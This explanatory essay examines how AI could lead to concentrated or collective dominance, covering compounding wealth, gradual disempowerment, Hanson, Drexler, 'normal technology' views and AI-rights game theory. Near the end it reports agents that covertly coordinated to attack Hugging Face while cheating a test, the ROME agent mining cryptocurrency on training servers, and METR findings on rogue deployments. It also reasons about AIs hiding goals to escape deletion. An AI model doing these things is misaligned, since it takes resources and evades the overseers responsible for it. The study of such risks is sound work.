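An actor can also start with a tiny share of the world's wealth and end up with most of it if its wealth keeps growing faster than everyone else's. Suppose a company owns 0.1% of the world's wealth, and its holdings grow 20 percentage points a year faster than everybody else's. With continuous compounding, the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's after t years is

(1/999) × e^(0.2t)

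This reaches 1, meaning that the company owns half of everything, when t is ln(999)/0.2, or about 35 years. After 23 years it would own only about 9%, so others might not be alarmed until fairly late. The calculation assumes that for all 35 years nobody taxes away the difference, copies whatever produces it or seizes the assets.

Few fortunes today could keep up such a pace. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that full automation would remove some of the forces that prevent it. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because returns on capital fell and wages rose as capital accumulated. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. If robots could do all the work, however, extra machines would no longer need extra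 workers, and capital could keep earning high returns as it accumulated.

High returns also magnify the effect of small differences in saving. Suppose one investor reinvests 90% of their income from capital and another reinvests 70%. If capital earns 5% a year, the first investor's wealth grows one percentage point faster, and if they start with 0.1% of the pair's combined wealth, they would take almost 700 years to reach half. If capital earns 100% a year, the same difference in saving makes their wealth grow 20 points faster, and they would reach half in about 35 years.

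Trammell and Patel also expect access to investments to remain unequal. Much of the growth in AI has been in private companies, whose shares most people can't buy. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment and have underused workers operate it. When workers are no longer scarce anywhere, a country's income depends mostly on how much capital it already has.

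They propose a steep, worldwide tax on capital, but recognise that investors would try to avoid it. An investor with equal holdings in two countries can respond to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. With returns of 5%, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade, while with returns of 100% this takes a year at most. They add, citing Davidson, that a country which attracted enough capital this way might outgrow everyone who wanted to punish it.

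The economist Brian Albrecht disputes how far this process could go in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026). Unless machines can replace people perfectly in every task, capital's share of income approaches 100% only if capital accumulates without limit. For that, each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and reward the saver who funded it. Advanced AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year as better models appear. If savers also want a 3% return, every new machine has to earn 33% a year, no matter how many already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income. Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers by lowering wages, because people would save less and firms would have fewer machines.

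His argument implies a limit on how much capital the world accumulates, but one owner could still gain at the expense of others within that limit. Rapid obsolescence, however, makes it hard to rely on an early lead. Equipment that loses 30% of its value each year is worth less than 3% of its original price after ten years, so the leader has to keep buying the newest machines, and a latecomer can buy them too if somebody will sell.

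Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts the arithmetic in *Dos Capital* but thinks its important assumptions are unstated. Trammell and Patel take for granted that property rights will survive and that humans will remain the main owners. Mowshowitz expects that if AIs could own property, they would be the best investors and end up with nearly all of it. He also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* finds it odd to imagine such capable AI still under human control and subject to today's property laws.

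These objections make it harder to predict which people would end up rich, but something other than a person could still end up dominant. They also show a weakness in accumulation as a route to power, since owning half the world's factories is useful only while courts and police enforce that ownership. For most of those 35 years, the growing company would depend on governments that could still change the law.

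### Copies instead of colleagues

A large company can spread the cost of research or a factory over more sales, and its divisions can supply each other without each adding a profit margin. But it also has more people who want different things. A hundred employees form 4,950 possible pairs, and a thousand form almost 500,000. Managers have to monitor staff, settle disputes and guard against people who care more about promotion than the company's success. At some point these costs outweigh the benefits of size.

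Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AI could remove most of this limit. If all the workers are AIs loyal to the chief executive, nearly all the costs of conflicting aims disappear, and the company can expand across much more of the economy. Judging by efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run everything. Some governments might reach the same conclusion, nationalise their industries and put them all under a single AI. They could then outcompete countries that refused.

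The argument depends on the copies staying loyal, but Omohundro's point about copies that don't fully trust one another gives reason to doubt that they would. Size could also be a disadvantage even if they did, because copies of one AI might all miss the same opportunity or fall for the same attack, while different firms would try different things.

Even if Dai is right about efficiency, economies of scale don't by themselves favour any particular country. If the United States and China had equally good AI, each could run its economy with copies of its own system. Both would become more productive, and neither would gain on the other. For size to produce a single winner, the leader would also need much better AI than its rivals. Economies of scale would then widen the gap.

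In Dai's scenario, countries might also differ in their willingness to let an AI run the economy. A dictatorship might put its whole economy under one AI while a democracy with equally good technology refused. The democracy could fall steadily behind, but it wouldn't disappear as a bankrupt company does. It would keep its territory, its army and its own AI, and could still copy the dictatorship's methods if its voters changed their minds.

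## The case that AI systems could dominate together, without a single winner

People could lose control of their country even if it kept its territory, army and elections, and without a foreign rival defeating it or an AI planning its downfall. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen if companies, officials and ordinary users hand work to AI whenever it does the work better or more cheaply. After enough such choices, people as a group would have little say in how the economy, the culture or the state develops, even though many AIs with different owners would still be competing with one another.

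### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve human interests partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they depend on people to function. A firm needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so neither can neglect people too badly for too long. AI that fills these roles removes that dependence, even if no law changes.

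Most people get their income and much of their bargaining power from work. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that American workers' share of national income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. It also estimates that further automation would raise average wages, so a falling share doesn't by itself show that workers are losing out. But if AI could do every job, workers couldn't gain bargaining power by threatening to strike, because nobody would need their labor.

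Firms might even automate faster than is good for them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a market in which a firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but every firm loses some of that worker's spending. Each firm therefore automates more than they would all choose together, even when they can see that demand is about to collapse. If they agreed to hold back, each would have a reason to break the agreement. A universal basic income would support the people who lost their jobs but would not change the incentive to automate. The model is deliberately simple, and in the past new kinds of work have largely made up for the work that was lost.

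The need for human labour has also kept culture within limits. A movement that told its followers to stop working or eating would lose out to others, because its members would grow poor or die. If AI ran the farms and factories, such a movement could prosper. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that the old limits would disappear, but expects people with money to keep choosing what they consume and to copy neighbours who are visibly flourishing. His answer works only if people's tastes don't come mainly from the culture AI produces.

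### Labour and political power

In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some of their wealth and power to democratic states because they feared riots and strikes, which would have disrupted their factories. Their need for capable workers also gave them reason to support public schools and healthcare. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that AI and humanoid robots could remove both motives.

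Even a feudal lord depended on a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and the peasants who grew his food. By contrast, Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and do its housework. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the state has nothing to tax, and the family would gain nothing materially from a basic income for everyone else. Revolt would be harder too. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which helped to quell it.

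Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case. It doesn't require one company to monopolise AI, since cheap and widely available AI could also make workers dispensable. But the rulers in his scenario are rich families, not AI systems. He explains how most of humanity could lose its influence, but not how those families could lose theirs.

Oil states offer a rough test of his argument. Their rulers can live on oil revenue without much help from their citizens, and *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) predicts that governments that live on AI revenue will neglect their people in the same way. The paper exaggerates when it says that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens but allow them little power, so a state can look after people it doesn't need and still ignore their opinions.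 Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to pass AI taxes early, while governments still have reasons to listen to their citizens.

Those reasons may not disappear soon. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) examines several possible shocks to the European Union, including one in which automation spreads to another tenth of private-sector tasks. Labour's share of income would then fall by 8 to 10 percentage points, up to twice the fall in labour's share in the global corporate sector between 1975 and 2012. This would strain governments that rely on taxing wages, but they would still need most of their workers.

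### How one loss weakens the remedy for another

People who lose one kind of influence can often use another to make up for it. Workers whose pay falls can vote for higher taxes on capital, voters whose government ignores them can strike, and journalists can expose either problem. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would weaken all of these remedies at the same time.

Suppose AI replaces most of a country's workers. Those workers can no longer strike, and they have less money to give to political parties or newspapers. AI companies pay most of the country's taxes, so ministers hesitate to regulate them. Ministers also rely on AI to draft laws and estimate their effects. Much of the public gets its news from AI and may come to see the handover of control to AI as natural or even admirable. This can happen without the AIs conspiring, as long as each is good at the job its owner gave it.

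The same links could protect people. A country with prosperous citizens, honest media and a responsive government can use any two of these to defend the third. The links harm people only if an early loss is too large or too quick to repair, and nobody knows how large that loss would have to be.

### Infrastructure that no longer works without AI

Relying on AI can also make people more dependent on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a process in which AI sets the pace of an operation, people need more AI to keep up, and eventually they can't remove it from essential infrastructure and markets without risking a collapse.

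An electricity grid shows what would make AI systems hard to remove. The example is hypothetical, because AI has only just begun to enter control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) discusses one of the first tools there, which offers human operators a choice of plans for relieving overloaded lines.

Suppose a grid operator has 100 trained control-room staff when it hands over to AI. It stops hiring, and a tenth of the remaining staff leave each year, so after ten years it has 35. Suppose also that people can safely run the lines at 70% of their capacity and AI can run them at 85%. As new factories and data centres connect, the load rises from 70% of capacity by 1.5 percentage points a year. On the first day, the operator could return to human control without cutting off any customers. After five years, it would have to cut off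 about 10% of demand, and after ten years nearly 18%.

The staff would be easier to replace than the missing capacity. In Electricity Forum's *How do you replace the retiring experts?*, an old trade article, a manager describes a programme that taught recruits three of the six control-room jobs. The company had allowed 18 months, but most recruits finished in six months. A determined operator could probably rebuild its staff within a few years, but it would also have to build more lines or persuade its customers to manage with less power.

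Passing a course doesn't replace long experience, though. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that removing an AI system doesn't bring back the judgement and tacit knowledge it displaced. Research cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) found that airline pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control skills better than the thinking skills they need to fly by hand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that recruits who learn the job with AI may never develop those skills. Aviation and nuclear regulators already encourage or require recent practice. A grid regulator could similarly require staff to run the system without AI one day a month, but the operator would pay for this every year to guard against something that might never happen.

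Retraining would be much harder if AIs also wrote the control software, scheduled the repairs and ran the training school. Carvalho adds that AI companies could wait until a customer had cut its workforce and then raise their prices. Competition would limit the price increases, because a customer that could no longer go back to human workers could still switch to another AI.

### Whether the owners would stay in charge

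People would presumably still own the AIs. Davidson argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition doesn't force owners to give up their property, since an investor could let an AI make money without supervision and still keep the profits.

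David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied with examples from English history in a podcast interview about the paper. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. English kings went from absolute power to a ceremonial role. But the new industrial wealth went to other people, not to machines. And Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, so the kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

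Owners might lose control more quietly if AI managed their property for them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which AIs begin to administer the proceeds of their own work, through legal rights, people they control or illegal means, and end up with nearly all physical capital. Mowshowitz expects the same outcome if AIs can own property. This outcome seems to require misaligned AIs, which don't do what the people responsible for them intend. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misalignment or leave a few people in charge. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

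Defenders of the argument reply that an AI can be loyal to an institution without being loyal to anyone in it. A ministry's AI might protect the ministry's budget and procedures while the minister signs whatever it drafts. Similarly, Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has no real say in them. A minister who noticed could try to change the AI's instructions, but other officials would have good reason to stop any one person from being able to redirect a government's AIs at will, since that person would be close to a dictator.

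### Voters, warnings and backlash

Voters could also make AI companies share their gains. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, notes that the US government could tax or expropriate the leading AI companies, or stop automation by law, which gives the industry a reason to placate American voters. Countries without a leading AI developer lack this power over the industry. When Anthropic first released Claude Mythos 5 to selected customers in 2026, none were firms or governments outside the United States. Redistribution is therefore more likely to help Americans than people in most other countries, and it still depends on the US government continuing to respond to its voters.

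Well-aligned AIs might warn people before it was too late. Davidson thinks truthful, superhuman advisers would tell leaders that they were about to lose power. Only a few governments and companies would have to cooperate, and a gradual process would give them time. He then tries to make the best case against his own view by imagining about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models for customers. In this scenario, people prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks, so companies sell more of those, and people who want the truth become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected.

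There is some evidence that people like AI that undermines their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. These riskier conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who was leaving feedback could explain that. Some users sent messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These effects on individuals reveal little about whether people are losing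 control of governments or companies.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a measure for whole societies, the Cultural Human Influence Index, which is a weighted average of four scores: how much popular culture people create, how much people decide what gets distributed, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. Each country would choose its own weights, which makes comparisons difficult. A good score on one part could also hide a collapse in another.

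People might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he expects people to organise and fight back, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. They would have to act while strikes and protests still worked, and a country that restricted AI on its own might fall behind others that didn't.

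### What would make the position last

Even if people could play competing AIs off against each other, they wouldn't necessarily regain influence. Chimpanzees didn't regain their forests when humans fought wars with one another, because humans controlled the forests whichever side won. The comparison doesn't hold if some of the AIs work faithfully for people. Rivalry between AIs is much more useful to people who still have some working for them, because those people would share in their AIs' success.

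A collective position of this kind could outlast any of its members. If an AI company went bankrupt or a model failed, another AI would take over the work. Nobody would be in overall charge, so the arrangement wouldn't be a singleton, but it could still be a lock-in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

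The hypothetical grid operator doesn't meet that definition after ten years, because it could still return to human control if it had a few years, enough money and a government willing to ration electricity. For AI dominance to last, people would have to lose the ability to take back control almost everywhere, because any country that kept its engineers could help train everyone else's.

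## The case that leads fade and rivals keep their place

Engineers can teach one another to build an AI, just as they can teach one another to run a power grid. To stay ahead for good, a project would have to keep outdoing everyone outside it, including people who had studied its products, hired its staff or had the same idea themselves. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, has long doubted that any project could do this.

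### Many small innovations

Hanson rejects the story in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big improvement to the design of its AI, and the AI soon outgrows everyone else. He describes this story in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion*. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson sets out what it would take. The advance would have to be very large, improve abilities of nearly every kind and stay secret for a long time. Few technologies have had even one of these features. The AI would also have to become an agent with very different goals without its owners noticing, despite heavy testing and monitoring. He puts the chance of all this at much less than 1%.

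How far ahead a team gets by keeping innovations secret depends on how much each one improves its AI. Suppose an AI's ability doubles through 100 equally useful innovations, each adding about 0.7%. A team that keeps ten of them to itself is only about 7% ahead. If a single discovery produces the whole doubling, a team that keeps it secret has an AI twice as capable as anyone else's.

Hanson thinks most complicated things improve in the first way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he observes that academics like to reduce a subject to a few simple essences, while living things and industries improve through many small changes. In response to Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees, he reads the research as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, not from a new design.

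Hanson still thinks AI could bring rapid change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to him, quotes his forecast that AI could move the world economy from doubling about every fifteen years to a much faster kind of growth, with another such jump perhaps a year or two later. But he expects the economy as a whole to speed up, because any one innovation is tiny compared with it. He also expects the change to take about a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. The reply points out that he is extrapolating from his own table of past growth rates. There have been very few changes of that size, so the decade is a rough guess.

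The best answer to Hanson is that a project could gain a runaway lead without a big discovery. If its AI did its research, it could make thousands of small improvements in-house, and these would compound above the threshold that Eth and Davidson describe. Rivals would find these improvements harder to copy than a product's visible features, because they can't see the changes to how it was trained.

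Hanson's three conditions may also occur together more often than he allows. If they were independent and each held one time in ten, all three would hold one time in a thousand. But a better way for machines to learn would probably be both a large advance and a broad one. Breadth is already common among language models, since the same model can write code, draft contracts and plan experiments. This casts doubt on Hanson's claim that broad advances are rare. The evidence better supports his claim about secrecy, because competitors have kept catching up with the leading models.

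Hanson denies that one project could reach dominance, but not that AIs could reach it together. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he expects artificial life to take over the Earth eventually and thinks the new rulers are unlikely to be much like us.

### Services with many owners

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether there would be a single AI to dominate. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) looks at how people develop AI systems, what tasks the systems perform and what they make possible, whereas most earlier writing on superintelligence had imagined a mind with its own goals. He concludes that advanced AI could be a large collection of services. *Comprehensive AI Services*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, quotes his view that agents are one class of product, "rather than a natural or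 necessary engine of progress in themselves".

A drug company, for example, might buy protein designs from one supplier, trial plans from a second and safety checks from a third. Each supplier's AI system would do a limited job and stop. Together the systems might be far better at developing drugs than any human team, but none would have a plan for the world, and the company could replace any one of them.

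Drexler thinks AI research can be divided in the same way, with one system proposing a new method, another testing it and a third looking for mistakes. Progress could then accelerate without any system redesigning itself. The fast-jump argument assumes that the AI doing the research also ends up with the power, and dividing the work this way would undermine that assumption.

But many customers want agents. Someone who wants to make money would rather have one AI that earns it than many services to manage. Developers have also found it easier to train one general model and adapt it to many jobs than to train a separate model for each. A thousand services may therefore run on the same few models, and a fault in one model could appear in every service built on it.

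AI systems that are meant to work separately may also start to coordinate. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them were supposed to be working alone but found a way to communicate, and 700 worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They were trying to cheat on the test, not to seize power, but the incident is still a problem for any plan that relies on keeping each system to its own task. It also weakens the case for Hanson's confidence in testing, since these agents escaped while their owner was evaluating them.

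Even if Drexler is right about the technology, he hasn't shown that the services would have many owners. One company could own them all, or a government could direct them all towards a single aim. His model gives a reason to doubt that an AI would come to dominate on its own, but much less reason to doubt that people could use AI to dominate others.

### Ability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the whole discussion gives too much weight to what AI can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which nobody treats as a separate species. They intend "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. In their view, people can and should stay in control of AI, without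 drastic policies or a technical breakthrough.

Their main point is that ability is different from power. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains a diagram in which they contrast two views of how people might lose control. In the first, a more capable AI is more or less automatically a more powerful one, so safety depends on controlling the AI itself. In the second, ability becomes power only if people and institutions let it. For instance, an AI might be better at lending than anyone in a bank, but it can't lend any money until the bank gives it access to the accounts. The bank can also cap the size of its loans, require a manager to approve them and take away its access.

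A new method also takes time to change the economy. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users do simple things with it, like making small apps, and eventually people reorganise their work or habits around it. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, a model can do well on a test and still be too unreliable to sell. Narayanan expects the full effects to take decades.

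If this is right, no project can win the race by being first to reach a certain level of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in another essay, which *At a glance* lists among their most important, that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of ability would have sudden effects. This directly contradicts the fast-jump view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains why they find it hard to see a middle ground between their position and *AI 2027*.

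One reply is that the developer can use a new model for its own research the day training finishes, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. If that research then accelerates, slow adoption elsewhere would hurt everyone else, since the company's rivals, customers and regulators would still be learning to use last year's model. This reply depends heavily on whether AI can do the research.

In 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the central question from each of two high-quality, unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The papers' authors graded the results. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026), the agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026)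 argues that the usual tests miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks whose answers are easy to check.

Two papers are a small sample, and the result describes the models of mid-2026. It also gives some support to the opposite view, that leads last. Engineering is a large part of AI research, so a company whose agents do all of it can already try many more ideas, even if people still have to think of the good ones.

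Institutions also might not keep saying no. dkalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to remove many obstacles to adoption. A bank that limits the loans its AI can make may lose business to one that doesn't. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe consists of decisions to give in to such pressure, each made by someone with the authority to refuse.

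Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's ability to withstand harm than have governments restrict what companies may release. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) responds to a critic who agrees that AI's economic effects have so far been those of a normal technology, but thinks its risks are not normal. He points to cyberattacks, biological weapons and abilities that emerge unplanned. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, so the protection the two prefer is mostly not in place.

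After the AI progress of 2026, the economy still looks roughly as they predicted, but their confidence that AI is a tool people can keep under control seems less justified since the attack on Hugging Face. Their argument also doesn't rule out a slow accumulation of power. In July 2026, Narayanan and Akash Kapur warned that AI companies might lock in their business customers, as software companies have done before.

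### Trade instead of conquest

The writer Matthew Barnett accepts that AIs may become powerful and have goals that people don't share, but he questions why they would fight. In *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, he suggests that an AI that could own property and sell its work could instead get a job and buy whatever it wanted. People would keep some power too, for example by owning capital.

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, another of his posts, applies this to an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If the AI is about as capable as a person, stealing is a poor strategy, because it might get caught and switched off, and then it would make no paperclips. If it is allowed to own a factory, it can make them openly. But if it has no rights, its owner can delete it at any time for having the wrong goal, so it has good reason to hide the goal and try to escape.

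The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model this idea as a game between humans and AIs in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower it permanently. Shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
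|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, though each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it assumes that striking first brings an advantage and that each side can expect to gain from defeating the other.

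Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted. Humans would still make AIs work for them, but would treat them somewhat better. Suppose AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500 when humans exploit AIs and the AIs obey. The AIs then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone, which is worth 3,000 to humans. The arrangement is fragile because it must give AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, or over 4,000 in total. If a one-sided attack originally yielded only 3,999, no division would work. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

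Contracts are different because both sides profit from keeping them. Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack. So neither side wants to attack if it expects the other to keep trading.

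Rights don't remove the bad outcome, however. If one side expects an attack, it should still attack first, because 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the new game a stag hunt, in which the players do well only if they trust each other. How much trust they need depends on what trade is worth. Let V be the total value of future trade to an AI, and p the chance that humans will attack. Peace is the better choice if

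p < (V − 5,000) / (V − 4,000)

A one-in-a-thousand chance of attack is enough to make the AI strike when V is 5,001, but when V is 10,000 it should keep the peace even if it thinks an attack is 80% likely. Granting rights could also help by showing the AIs that humans intend to trade.

Peace is worth more than attacking only if the players are patient enough. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades before peace is the better choice, but if the discount is high enough, no number of trades will do. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later one is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d, which exceeds the 5,000 prize for attacking only if d is below 0.06%. At one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year. An AI that saw a greater chance than that of trade ending each year would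 do better to attack, however many trades it might otherwise make. The numbers are invented, but any version of the game has some such limit. The game also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, although trade makes both sides richer and so gives each more to seize.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But no group in these studies could have wiped out the other with little loss to itself.

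### When one side is far stronger

Salib and Goldstein also describe a war over a fixed stock of resources. War would destroy 20% of the stock, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect to get 40% of the original stock by fighting, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

Now suppose the AIs have a 99% chance of winning, and the war would destroy only 1% of everything. Fighting would give the AIs about 98% on average and humans about 1%. A peaceful deal could still leave both sides better off than war, but humans would get only between 1% and 2%. Even if humans legally owned half, the AIs would gain by ignoring the law.

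A commenter on Barnett's post makes this point more bluntly. He argues that as AIs grow stronger, bargaining turns into extortion, and anyone who gives in once can expect a larger demand soon afterwards. Eventually, the AIs might offer people a painless death in return for not resisting, which is technically still better for both sides than a war. He also doubts that property rights would make an AI behave. An AI that gets more paperclips by owning a factory might get even more by also secretly releasing a pandemic. Barnett replies that people mostly avoid such schemes because they tend to fail, and that good laws could make them fail for AIs too, which is convincing if the police can catch the AI.

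Salib and Goldstein argue that even a much stronger AI might need people. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of chips might still pay people to maintain its servers, however clever it became, because steering a repair robot would use chip time that could go to more valuable work.

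The principle works only if the AI is short of something people can live without, such as AI chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy, which people do need, would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. The principle also doesn't guarantee a living wage, because the AI would never pay a person more than it would cost the AI to do the job itself, which could be less than the price of food.

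For these reasons, they would not give AIs every right that people have. They oppose rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and full privacy, and would forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. These measures are meant to stop a moderately powerful AI from becoming one that has nothing to fear and no need to trade. They think giving rights to an AI that had already reached that point would make no difference.

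The events of 2026 have hardly tested the argument, because AIs still can't own property or enforce contracts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke rules to get better results, as Barnett's critic would expect, but they had no lawful way to bargain.

Barnett thinks AIs and people who upgrade their minds will come to hold most of the world's wealth and influence, while everyone else lives in something like a comfortable retirement. His argument is therefore about whether the change would be peaceful. It gives no reason to think that AIs couldn't reach a dominant position, or that people could later take it back.

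## What AI systems can acquire and hold today

No AI yet owns a factory, which is what Barnett's paperclip maker aims for. But AI agents, which use tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, have taken computing power that nobody offered them, and researchers have given other agents real money and told them to run a business. An agent can take resources without being able to keep them, and can take and keep them without wanting them for the long term. Most of the evidence so far is about agents taking resources, so it doesn't directly address the argument that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to want them.

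### Processors diverted to mining

The clearest case of an agent taking compute is ROME, a model that an Alibaba-linked team trained to write software and do other work on a computer. The agent attempted tasks in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the training rewarded successful attempts. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, says the team first suspected an outside intruder or a mistake in its own settings. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's records with the agent's, the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which ROME was running code. Among other things, the agent had been using training processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that a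 cryptocurrency network rewards with new coins.

The mining slowed down training, raised the team's costs and exposed it to legal trouble. The tasks did not include instructions to mine, and mining was not needed to complete them.

ROME could therefore take compute, but it is unclear why it did so. The team calls the violations "instrumental side effects" of learning to use tools, which suggests that the mining served some further goal, though it is hard to see which one. Omohundro's chess robot would seek money to buy chess books, but coins would not obviously have helped ROME finish a programming task. Mining software is common in public code, and hackers often install it on servers they break into, so a model that had learned from such code might simply run it while trying things out. A flaw in the reward could also have encouraged the mining.

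*Let It Flow* does not report how much ROME mined or for how long, and its account of the incident includes none of the agent's reasoning, so it can't show whether the agent had a long-term motive. Better evidence would be an agent saving its coins and returning for them in later episodes, or spending them on more computing power.

ROME also had no secure control over the processors it took, which still belonged to their owner. The owner's ordinary security tools noticed the traffic. The team then built tasks with hidden security traps and produced examples of safe behaviour for training the agent.

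### Agents running without permission

METR, an independent evaluator, looked for similar risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was particularly interested in rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models. METR published the results in May 2026 as its first Frontier Risk Report.

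According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

This gap between starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going reflects what the agents were good at. Starting one is largely an engineering problem, and the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. Keeping it going requires outwitting people who are trying to stop it, and the agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

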